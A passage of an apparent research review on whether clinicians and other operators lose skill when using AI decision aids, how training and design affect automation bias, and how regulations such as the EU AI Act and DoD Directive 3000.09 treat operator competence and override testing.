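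It is also unclear whether the doctors lost a skill through lack of use. They still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and their 648 unaided procedures in three months were not far below the earlier 795. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen while an AI system was marking polyps. This looks more like complacency carrying over into unaided work than like forgetting.

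The distinction affects the remedy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that takes its title from the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who rely on a tool may sensibly redirect their attention to other parts of the job. They recommend periods of "AI-off practice" and separate audits of performance with and without AI. The audits are a good idea, but the Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, and if the AI did cause the drop, that practice did not prevent it.

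In a published reply to the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, three of the Polish study's authors said the study was meant to generate hypotheses rather than give definitive answers. They agreed that the field needs rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real. They also repeated the original paper's point that if exposure to AI makes doctors worse without it, trials comparing doctors' performance with and without AI have exaggerated its benefit.

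### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

Two later studies found no lasting loss. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors (53, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026)) at one Japanese hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, their adenoma detection rate without AI did not fall. Doctors who started with a high rate continued to improve, and the rest stayed about the same.

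An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes this as the "first robust evidence" against deskilling, but notes that developers of the AI system were on the study team. It also contrasts the result with a decline among doctors in Poland, whom it wrongly describes as "less experienced"; all 19 were veterans. Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, and that improvement could hide a small loss of skill.

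A letter titled *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) reports that doctors in the Japanese study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the aid draws attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. If so, the problem is what doctors miss while using the aid rather than a loss of skill.

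Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 Norwegian doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. Their study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
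| 7 less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were alternating between days with and without AI when researchers measured them, and suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is removed. That could reconcile the Norwegian results with the Polish ones, but not with those from Japan, where AI was also available for only half of the procedures.

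The Norwegian trial is too small to rule out a modest loss. A simple calculation for the experienced group gives a range from a fall of about five points to a rise of about three, which overlaps much of the Polish interval. The doctors also estimated polyp size by eye, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Co-author Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the Norwegian trial, told Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. On present evidence, experienced doctors who still do much of their work unaided probably lose little lasting skill, although they may pay less attention while the aid is part of their routine.

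### Trainees who never learn the unaided task

All the doctors in these studies had learned colonoscopy before they used AI. Even the less experienced Norwegians had performed at least 100, and the Japanese study excluded novices. The results therefore provide no evidence about doctors who learn with the aid from the start.

People usually relearn a lost skill faster than they first learned it, so a short refresher may be enough for them, but a trainee who never had the skill needs the full course. Casner and colleagues attributed their pilots' lasting hand-flying skills to early mastery, and warned that their findings might no longer hold if initial training put less emphasis on manual flying.

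Some evidence suggests that people learn less when an aid does the work. Lenharo describes a trial at the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was especially large on questions that required them to find errors in the code, as overseers of AI-written code must. The trial covered one short task, so it does not show how engineers would differ after years of training.

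An aid can also keep supervisors from noticing that a trainee lacks skill, because the trainee's results with it can look good from the first week. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that AI may be a crutch for trainees and conceal their lack of skill until somebody removes the AI.

Not every skill is worth preserving. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it. The older skill matters less because surgeons can now use the newer techniques to fix many of the problems that arise with them. Until an AI aid can correct its own mistakes, somebody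 has to be able to recognise and correct them, and trainees should reach a set standard without the aid before they rely on it.

### Practice intervals for each setting

As a rough estimate from the reviews, if people lose half of their trained accuracy in 6.5 months at a steady rate, they lose a quarter in just over three. The four-month pilot study also found a clear loss of thinking skills. An employer who wants to keep most of the benefit of training should therefore have operators practise diagnosis and judgment about every three months. Overlearned physical routines can probably wait six months to a year.

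| Setting | Skill | Suggested practice | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Resuscitation and similar hands-on emergencies | A few minutes every month, or at least every three months | Good for CPR, from a randomised trial; weaker for other procedures |
| Hospital | Finding polyps or reading scans that staff see daily | Some unaided cases every week, with results recorded separately | Weak: the studies conflict, and none compared schedules |
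| Control room | Diagnosing faulty instruments; running a start-up by hand | Every three months, with different faults each time | Moderate: reviews and pilot studies, but no trial of intervals in control rooms |
| Air defense | Identifying doubtful aircraft without the software's classification | Short exercises every month and a full crew battle every three months | Weak: inferred from other jobs |

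The monthly exercises for air-defense crews allow for the Army's rapid turnover. The weekly cases for hospital staff are mainly meant to detect a decline in skill, since practice at that rate did not clearly prevent one in Poland.

A two-hour practice session every three months takes only eight hours a year, less than half a percent of a full-time job, plus the cost of an instructor and a simulator. Legal minimums can be much looser. The American rule for chemical plants, for example, allows three years between refresher courses. The evidence is strong enough to reject a three-year gap for skills that operators never use between courses, but not to say whether they should practice every two months or every four.

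### The study that would settle the matter

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI in a random order. A trial would also have to vary how often operators practise to show how much practice they need. Researchers could recruit operators who are about to receive a decision aid and randomly assign them to no unaided practice, a session every month or a session every three months, while a fourth group continues without the aid. They would test everyone without the aid at the start and after three, six and twelve months.

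The test cases need known answers and equal difficulty. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* explains that results from ordinary work can mislead because clinicians get more help with harder cases. Those who use an aid most may therefore seem to have lost skill when they have only had harder patients. The paper recommends measuring skill on matched cases that clinicians handle without AI.

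The trial would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, and more in practice because results from the same doctor tend to be similar. Using recorded cases with known answers would reduce that number and would also work for control rooms, where real faults are rare. Some of the groups should take another test several weeks after giving up the aid. If their scores recover without practice, the aid had affected their attention; otherwise, they had lost the skill.

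## Whether training stops people from following wrong advice

Regular practice can preserve an operator's own skill, but a skilled operator may still follow the aid when it is wrong, as many of the AutoCAMS students did. Employers also need to know whether any course makes people better at rejecting wrong advice.

Parasuraman and Manzey gave the best-known answer in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluding that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They added that it affects teams as well as individuals, and that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

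If training does not make people less likely to follow wrong advice, exposing operators to the aid's failures during training loses most of its purpose, and licensing can only be used to identify people who are already less susceptible. Employers would do better to redesign the job or give the aid full control of the tasks it does best. The case for requiring unaided skill would weaken less, because operators need that skill anyway when the aid is out of service.

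### The experiments behind the 2010 conclusion

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues produced much of the early evidence on training, in work for NASA during the 1990s. They began with airline pilots. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed or gave false information that other instruments contradicted, such as a message announcing an engine fire. When the pilots later explained their decisions, they often recalled signs of trouble that the simulator had never shown. An instructor who relies on operators' own accounts of what they checked may therefore be misled.

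Skitka then tested three kinds of instruction on 144 students, who used a simplified flight simulator alone or in pairs. The first group was told that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and the second that they must. The third was given the same order and also taught that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

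The aid gave six wrong instructions. Students in the first group followed an average of 3.84 of them, those in the second 3.31 and those in the third 2.59. The explanation reduced the share of wrong instructions that students followed from 64% to 43%. The order to check had no significant effect without the explanation, and neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member helped. No form of instruction reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern when they published the experiment in a journal in 2000.

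Omission errors may be harder to reduce because nothing prompts a student to check the gauges when the aid misses an event. Each instruction from the aid, by contrast, can remind her of the warning.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review discusses this experiment but leaves out the fall in commission errors. A 2001 follow-up by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues supports the review's argument better. Professional aircrews received similar training about automation bias and similar prompts, and neither had a detectable effect.

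A few minutes' explanation reduced automation bias but did not prevent it, since even the students it helped still followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions. The 2010 conclusion that training does not prevent the bias therefore does not mean that training changes nothing. It is less clear that the students became better judges of the aid, because Skitka did not report whether they also rejected more of its correct instructions. Another concern is that the benefit appeared in students and not in aircrews, who are closer to the people an employer has to train.

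### How much experience protects

A course of a few hours has to compete with what people learn from years on the job. The usual reference is the 2023 mammography experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the EDPS cited. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

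Three later studies also compared clinicians at different stages of their careers:

- Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, had 259 Swedish physicians and medical students diagnose ear infections from 21 photographs, three of which came with wrong advice.
- Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 Turkish radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases.
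- Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked about 20 American clinicians to assess real children's records, some with software that suggested whether the child had autism.

| Study | Group | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| | Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
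| | Very experienced | 82% | 46% |
| Hedman and colleagues | Medical students | 83% | 17% |
| | At least 11 years' work | 87% | 36% |
| Atman and colleagues (choice of next step) | Early residents | 77% | 45% |
| | Advanced residents | 91% | 89% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Still in medical training | 69% | 0% |
| | Medical training complete | 56% | 67% |

The more experienced group resisted wrong advice better in every study, but the size of the advantage varied widely. When the advice was wrong, the experienced participants in Dratsch's study still gave the wrong rating more often than the right one. Wrong advice hardly increased errors among Atman's advanced residents, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast radiology. The false risk estimates in that study typically differed from the accurate ones by 41 percentage points, which may have made them easy for an experienced reader to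 spot.

The Swedish study also tested people on the same photographs without advice. On the three that later came with wrong advice, students' accuracy fell from 35% unaided to 17% with the advice, and the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell from 56% to 36%. Both groups lost about 20 points, so the physicians did better than the students with wrong advice mainly because they were more accurate to begin with.

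The clinicians described as "trained" in the autism study had completed their medical training, but no participant had any formal education in AI, so the study is not evidence for courses on AI. The result also rests on about ten decisions, because only some participants received a wrong suggestion and each of them received just one.

These comparisons suggest that operators need to be good at the job itself. However, nobody can randomly assign people to 11 years of practice, and those who stay in a specialty that long may differ from newcomers in other ways. Dratsch's opening run of ten correct suggestions may also have contributed to the result, because it taught every reader to expect good advice, which is the opposite of failure-exposure training.

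### Errors that got past AI-trained physicians

AI literacy training is general instruction in how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them. Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues tested 44 physicians who had already received it. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically.

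Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, their first-choice diagnosis, and sensible next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from.

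The group given error-free advice scored an average of 84.9%, and the group given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference in the preprint was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time in the error-free group and 76.1% of the time in the planted-error group.

Twenty hours of instruction clearly did not fully protect the physicians from wrong advice, and the average loss understates the effect on the cases where the advice was flawed. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the whole loss came from the three with flawed advice, at about 28 points each. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never looked at the advice could not be misled by it, so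 those who did look may have lost about 40 points on each flawed case (28 ÷ 0.7).

But the trial cannot show that the course had no effect, because it compared good and bad advice only among physicians who had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30, so the course could have been useless or very useful. Qazi and colleagues designed the trial to find out whether trained physicians were still vulnerable to wrong advice. It answers that question well, but it does not support people who cite it as proof that AI literacy training fails.

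The trial has since passed peer review. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review that accepted only peer-reviewed studies as evidence, included it among the nine it appraised in detail. The review concluded that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

An error rate of 50% is also far higher than any hospital would accept. A physician who noticed one error had good reason to distrust the other recommendations, so a single error among a hundred good ones might mislead more people.

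An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether access to a language model helped 60 physicians. It has the same limitation, because all of them had received AI training. Goh's American physicians, who had no such training, gained almost nothing from GPT-4. Comparing the two trials would not isolate the effect of training, because the physicians, the cases and the models differed too.

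### Warnings attached to the case

After finding that trained physicians still followed wrong advice, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tried giving them help at the moment of decision. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes the study, in which 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

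Half of the physicians also received two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The other was a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on the average judgment of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain for something that takes seconds to read. The trial does not separate the effects of the two cues, but the traffic light probably contributed more, because a physician cannot use an average accuracy figure to decide which of six recommendations to doubt. The traffic light is in effect a second aid for detecting the first one's mistakes, so the trial supports redesigning the display rather than training the user.

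The gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the three other models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. When a model errs because a case is misleading, other models may err in the same way and show a green light. Physicians who have learned to rely on the light would then have even less reason to check.

### What AI literacy courses have been shown to change

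No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to AI literacy training or no training and then measured how much wrong advice each group followed. The available evidence is less direct.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared people who did an exercise playing the part of a language model with people who did not. The exercise raised their average score on an AI literacy questionnaire from 51.4 to 55.2, with the clearest gains on questions about data, programming and how AI works. The groups did not differ significantly on two questions about recognising AI persuasion and its influence. All the answers were self-ratings, and Skitka's first experiment had already shown that students' opinions about an aid can be poor predictors of their behaviour.

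Familiarity with AI also seems to be a weak safeguard, changing which explanations mislead people more than it improves their judgment. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer, then saw an AI's suggestion with an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong and the explanation was in words, people without AI experience switched to it 73.3% of the time. People with AI experience were most vulnerable to bar charts, which misled them 59.0% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched slightly less often than people without experience (47.1% versus 51.0%).

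*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* examined whether Romanian nurses followed hospital procedure when using a warning system at work. Nurses who knew more about the rules for AI were more likely to follow the procedure. Those who had attended governance training also followed it more often, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers weighted the groups to make them comparable. Nurses who follow the procedure may still miss errors.

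Employers have no good evidence that a certificate from an AI literacy course means an operator will avoid following wrong recommendations. The courses are general, so a physician may know that language models invent facts and still be unable to tell that a particular diagnosis is invented. The training may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as teaching staff what not to type into a chatbot.

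### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some researchers want people to record their own judgment before seeing the aid's recommendation, so that they will notice when the two differ. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this "independent first-pass assessment" for sepsis care, along with simulations in which the AI is deliberately wrong, but they did not test either.

In a 2026 study of skin diagnosis, clinicians resisted wrong explanations from an AI, while lay people often accepted them. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. One of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, explains in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it. This offers some support for forming a judgment before consulting the AI, but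 clinicians also know more about skin than lay people do, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested how recording a provisional answer before seeing an AI's advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, so they were no better at telling good advice from bad. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

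The kidney specialists who answered before seeing GPT-5's diagnosis were similarly reluctant to change their answers, and rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice.

People who decide before seeing an AI's advice do not always stick to their own answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays and then saw an AI's verdict. Their accuracy fell by 4.8 points when the AI was wrong (9.6 points among students) and rose by 13.4 points when it was right.

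In the Swedish ear-infection study, participants first diagnosed all 21 photographs unaided, then saw them again with the AI's advice. Hedman and colleagues published how often each kind of change in diagnosis occurred.

| First answer | AI's advice | Number of cases | Changed for the worse or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 322 | 174 became wrong (54%) |
| Wrong | Right | 1,530 | 784 became right (51%) |

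Participants changed their answers to match the AI's about as often when the change was a mistake as when it was an improvement. Their overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but only because the AI was right on 18 of the 21 photographs. The second round showed the photographs in a different order, so participants may not have remembered their first answers. This made the procedure weaker than one that shows both answers side by side.

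Deciding before seeing the advice probably helps most when people can form a sound opinion of their own. The kidney specialists could defend their answers, while the Swedish participants had been right on only 41% of the photographs that later came with wrong advice. Deciding first also takes time, so a radiologist can record a finding before opening the AI's report, but a Patriot crew with less than ten seconds cannot classify a track twice.

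### Making people answer for the result

Holding operators accountable is a cheaper remedy, if it works. Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some of their pilots that they would have to account for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Regardless of what they had been told, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make pilots careful, or careful pilots may just describe themselves as responsible.

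By contrast, in another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Professional pilots already work under rules that hold them responsible for the aircraft, so a researcher telling them they are accountable may add little to the responsibility they feel. If so, employers can expect little from reminding licensed operators that they are responsible.

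Accountability also affects whether people follow wrong advice. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions. They saw no AI results the first time. On the later occasions they saw supposed AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The researchers said in one session that these results would not be saved, and in others that they would be. The radiologists went along with false alarms somewhat more often when they believed the results would be saved.

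A radiologist who dismisses an aid's recorded warning leaves evidence that a lawyer could use if the patient turns out to have cancer, but she is unlikely to be sued for ordering an unnecessary scan. This kind of accountability encourages her to agree with the aid, much as scrutiny from superiors discouraged overrides at the Polish employment service. An employer who wants better judgment should review wrongly accepted recommendations as seriously as wrongly rejected ones.

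### The methods side by side

| Method | What it has changed | What it has not changed, or nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy training | Self-rated knowledge of AI | Effect on following wrong advice unmeasured; trained physicians still made many errors |
| A short explanation of automation bias | Students followed a third fewer wrong instructions | No fewer omission errors; no detectable effect on aircrews |
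| Failure-exposure training | Students checked more and missed fewer first failures | Little benefit for kinds of failure not practised; false overrides and long-term effect unmeasured |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Radiologists agreed with the AI less often | No better at telling right advice from wrong |
| Accountability | Students who had to justify their accuracy made fewer errors | No significant effect on pilots |

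Failure-exposure training has the best evidence of the five and is the only one that teaches people what a particular aid's errors look like. But nearly all the evidence for it, and for a short explanation, comes from students. The explanation takes so little time that an employer might as well include it in any course.

The 2010 conclusion therefore holds in a weaker form. No method has eliminated automation bias. Some methods have reduced it, but only for some kinds of error and mostly in non-professionals. This evidence is too weak to justify either abandoning training or relying on it alone where accepting wrong advice once could kill someone.

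### A trial that randomises the training

A decisive trial would randomly assign clinicians to three groups. The first would take a 20-hour AI literacy course, the second would spend the same time practising on the aid's errors with feedback, and the third would spend it on an unrelated clinical subject. Everyone would then work through 60 cases with the aid, which would give wrong recommendations in six. Three of these errors would be of kinds the second group had practised and three of new kinds, to show whether the practice also helps with unfamiliar errors. The researchers would repeat the test with new cases after six months.

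Studies of training would have to report the catch rate and the false override rate together. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people using one version of the interface overrode 43.8% of the AI's wrong advice and 32.2% of its right advice. With another version, they overrode 35.4% and 22.6%. The first version looks safer if only the errors caught are counted, but people using it were no better at telling wrong advice from right. Their d′, which measures that ability, was about 0.3, compared with 0.4 for the second version.

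The trial also needs to measure the mistakes that people would make without any advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows one way to do this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 simulated consultations, some with an AI assistant and some without. The assistant also ran in the background of the unaided consultations, where the doctors could not see it. When its suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. More than half of the matches that seemed to come from following the AI could therefore have been the doctors' own errors. The difference between the two figures was not statistically significant, so it remains unclear how much the assistant misled them.

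Suppose that untrained clinicians catch 40% of wrong recommendations and that a rise to 55% would justify the cost of a course. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, each group would need:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 170 decisions on wrong recommendations

The same clinician's decisions tend to resemble one another, which might double the number of decisions needed per group to 340. If each clinician sees six wrong recommendations, that means about 57 clinicians per group, or 171 across the three groups. This is nearly four times the size of Qazi's first trial, but small by the standards of medical research.

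Qazi and colleagues could answer part of the question sooner because they already have a course, a set of cases and a way of planting errors. They could invite physicians who have not taken the course and randomly assign each to take it before or after the test. Those who took it afterwards would provide the missing comparison, and every physician would still be trained.

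## Whether the ability to override can be tested and certified

The kind of trial Qazi and colleagues could run would show whether a course works on average, but an employer also needs to know whether a particular operator can reject a wrong recommendation. The obvious test uses seeded errors, which are recommendations an examiner knows are wrong and mixes with ordinary ones to see whether the operator catches them.

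People disagree about whether anyone should have to pass such a test. Some think a general duty to use competent staff is enough, because jobs vary too much for one rule and software changes faster than rules do. Ken Grubbs of the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, told Healthcare Dive that its new AI standards were deliberately "not too prescriptive" so that small hospitals could adapt them. His colleague William Walders said the chief operating officer of a small hospital sometimes also fixes the boiler.

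Others want operators to pass a test on the aid they supervise. They argue that nobody can tell whether an employer has met a duty of competence without watching what its operators do when the aid is wrong. Nuclear regulators chose testing decades ago, but the main rules written for AI rely on general duties.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 4 of the AI Act originally required suppliers and employers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened that duty from 27 July 2026. Employers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level in any individual. The legislators reasoned that strict obligations did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The change by itself may do little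 harm to safety, since nobody has shown that AI literacy courses stop people from following wrong advice, but it rules out Article 4 as the basis for an individual test.

Articles 14 and 26, which apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, matter more for overrides. Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These requirements are close to the definition of a meaningful override, although they do not mention time. Neither article specifies how to establish that a person is competent.

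The most specific staffing rule, in Article 14, covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Separate checks are sensible because a second crew member working alongside the first did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

The 2026 amendments postponed both articles without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital that installs a diagnostic aid in early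 2028 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 26.

The rules for some products may become lighter still. Where medical device law already provides equivalent protection, the European Commission can limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, and it has until August 2027 to specify which. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way. The European Union also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that reflect Article 14, but the regulation does not require it to do the same for Article 26. If an employer's decision aid is a safety component of a machine, any duty to provide competent overseers may therefore come only from general workplace-safety law.

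The amendments add Article 26 to the subjects on which the Commission must publish guidelines. The Commission could use those guidelines to recommend a practical test without new legislation. None of this will affect air-defense crews, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Rules for weapons and guidance for hospitals

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed services to certify that operators have been trained in what a system can do and how to use it. The services must also review that training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it.

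Under the directive, the services certify only that operators received training, which they could do without checking what anyone learned. The directive does not set a test, a pass mark or a retesting interval. Patriot crews also had certificates, and the soldiers around them regarded the entry-level one as a learner's permit.

According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The department does not seem to have published a new version since, so the 2023 text is still the one to use.

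The main guidance for American hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. CHAI's members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. *RUAIH* recommends that hospitals document how they will give users role-specific training and information about each tool. Hospitals decide whether a tool needs regular training.

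In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification that builds on this guidance. It certifies hospitals and health systems, not individual AI products (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*) or individual clinicians. Reviewers consider how well the organisation handles staff education and training, according to Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026). To help hospitals qualify, CHAI (2026) released eight sets of detailed guidance, including one on education, training and feedback. A hospital could follow the published guidance on training without ever showing staff a wrong AI recommendation.

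| Rule or guidance | What it requires | Test or pass mark for operators | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, disregard and stop the system | None | None |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | None | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Certification that operators have had training | None | Periodic review of the training, with no fixed period |
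| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Training suited to the user's role | None | The hospital decides |

### False weapons in airport X-rays

Airport security has used seeded tests since the 1990s. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener does not know which images are false. If she reports the inserted threat, she sees a message that it was a test and lets the bag through. If she passes the bag, a message shows what she missed. When she reports a threat in a bag without an inserted image, she or a colleague searches it. The software records her answers, so her employer can compare her results over time.

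The method gives screeners prompt feedback, which ordinary screening rarely provides, and tests them during normal work with passengers waiting. American law has also required a yearly proficiency review for screeners since 2001, and European rules require X-ray machine operators to recertify at least every three years.

In 2005, Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined whether these records can be used to judge individual screeners. They concluded that employers need to combine data over a long period and use a large, representative library of images. Employers also have to allow for how difficult each image is, because a gun seen from the side is much easier to recognise than one seen end-on in a crowded bag. Otherwise, a screener who gets harder images one month may appear to be getting worse.

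The records can also show whether training carries over to the job. In 2007, Schwaninger, Hofer and Olive Wetter reported that screeners who practised on a computer caught more of the projected threats at work afterwards. However, Schwaninger's group had developed the training software, and the projected images resembled the practice images more closely than a real terrorist's bag might. Research on failure-exposure training lacks comparable evidence from working professionals.

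Good results with projected images do not guarantee good security. In 2015, news organisations reported that undercover investigators had got mock explosives or banned weapons past American checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some of these failures did not involve X-rays. In one, an officer patted down an investigator and missed a fake bomb taped to his back. Threat image projection tests one step of the work, and nobody can compare its scores with the miss rate for real weapons, because missed weapons usually go unrecorded.

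The airport test also measures something slightly different from an override, because the screener looks for a threat herself, whereas the operator of a decision aid has to resist a recommendation. To test overrides, an airport could plant a bag that contains a weapon but that the scanner's automatic detection has marked as clear. A hospital could pair a scan that shows a tumour with an AI report that labels it normal.

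### Scoring both kinds of mistake

An operator who rejects every recommendation will catch every seeded error. A test therefore has to include correct recommendations too, and might require operators to catch at least 80% of the errors and reject no more than 5% of the correct recommendations. These limits should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

An override should count only if the operator makes it in time. If the column will overfill in twelve minutes, rejecting the aid's advice after fifteen should be scored as a failure. The examiner should also record whether the operator's own decision was right.

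How many seeded errors does a test need? Suppose an operator's true catch rate is exactly 80%. Her chance of catching every one of *n* errors is 0.8 multiplied by itself *n* times:

0.8¹³ ≈ 5.5%  0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%

An operator must catch 14 errors out of 14 to show, with 95% confidence, that her catch rate is at least 80%. Fourteen is the smallest number for which an operator with an 80% catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching every error. An operator who misses one needs a longer test.

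| Catch rate to be shown with 95% confidence | Errors needed if she misses none | If she misses one | If she misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

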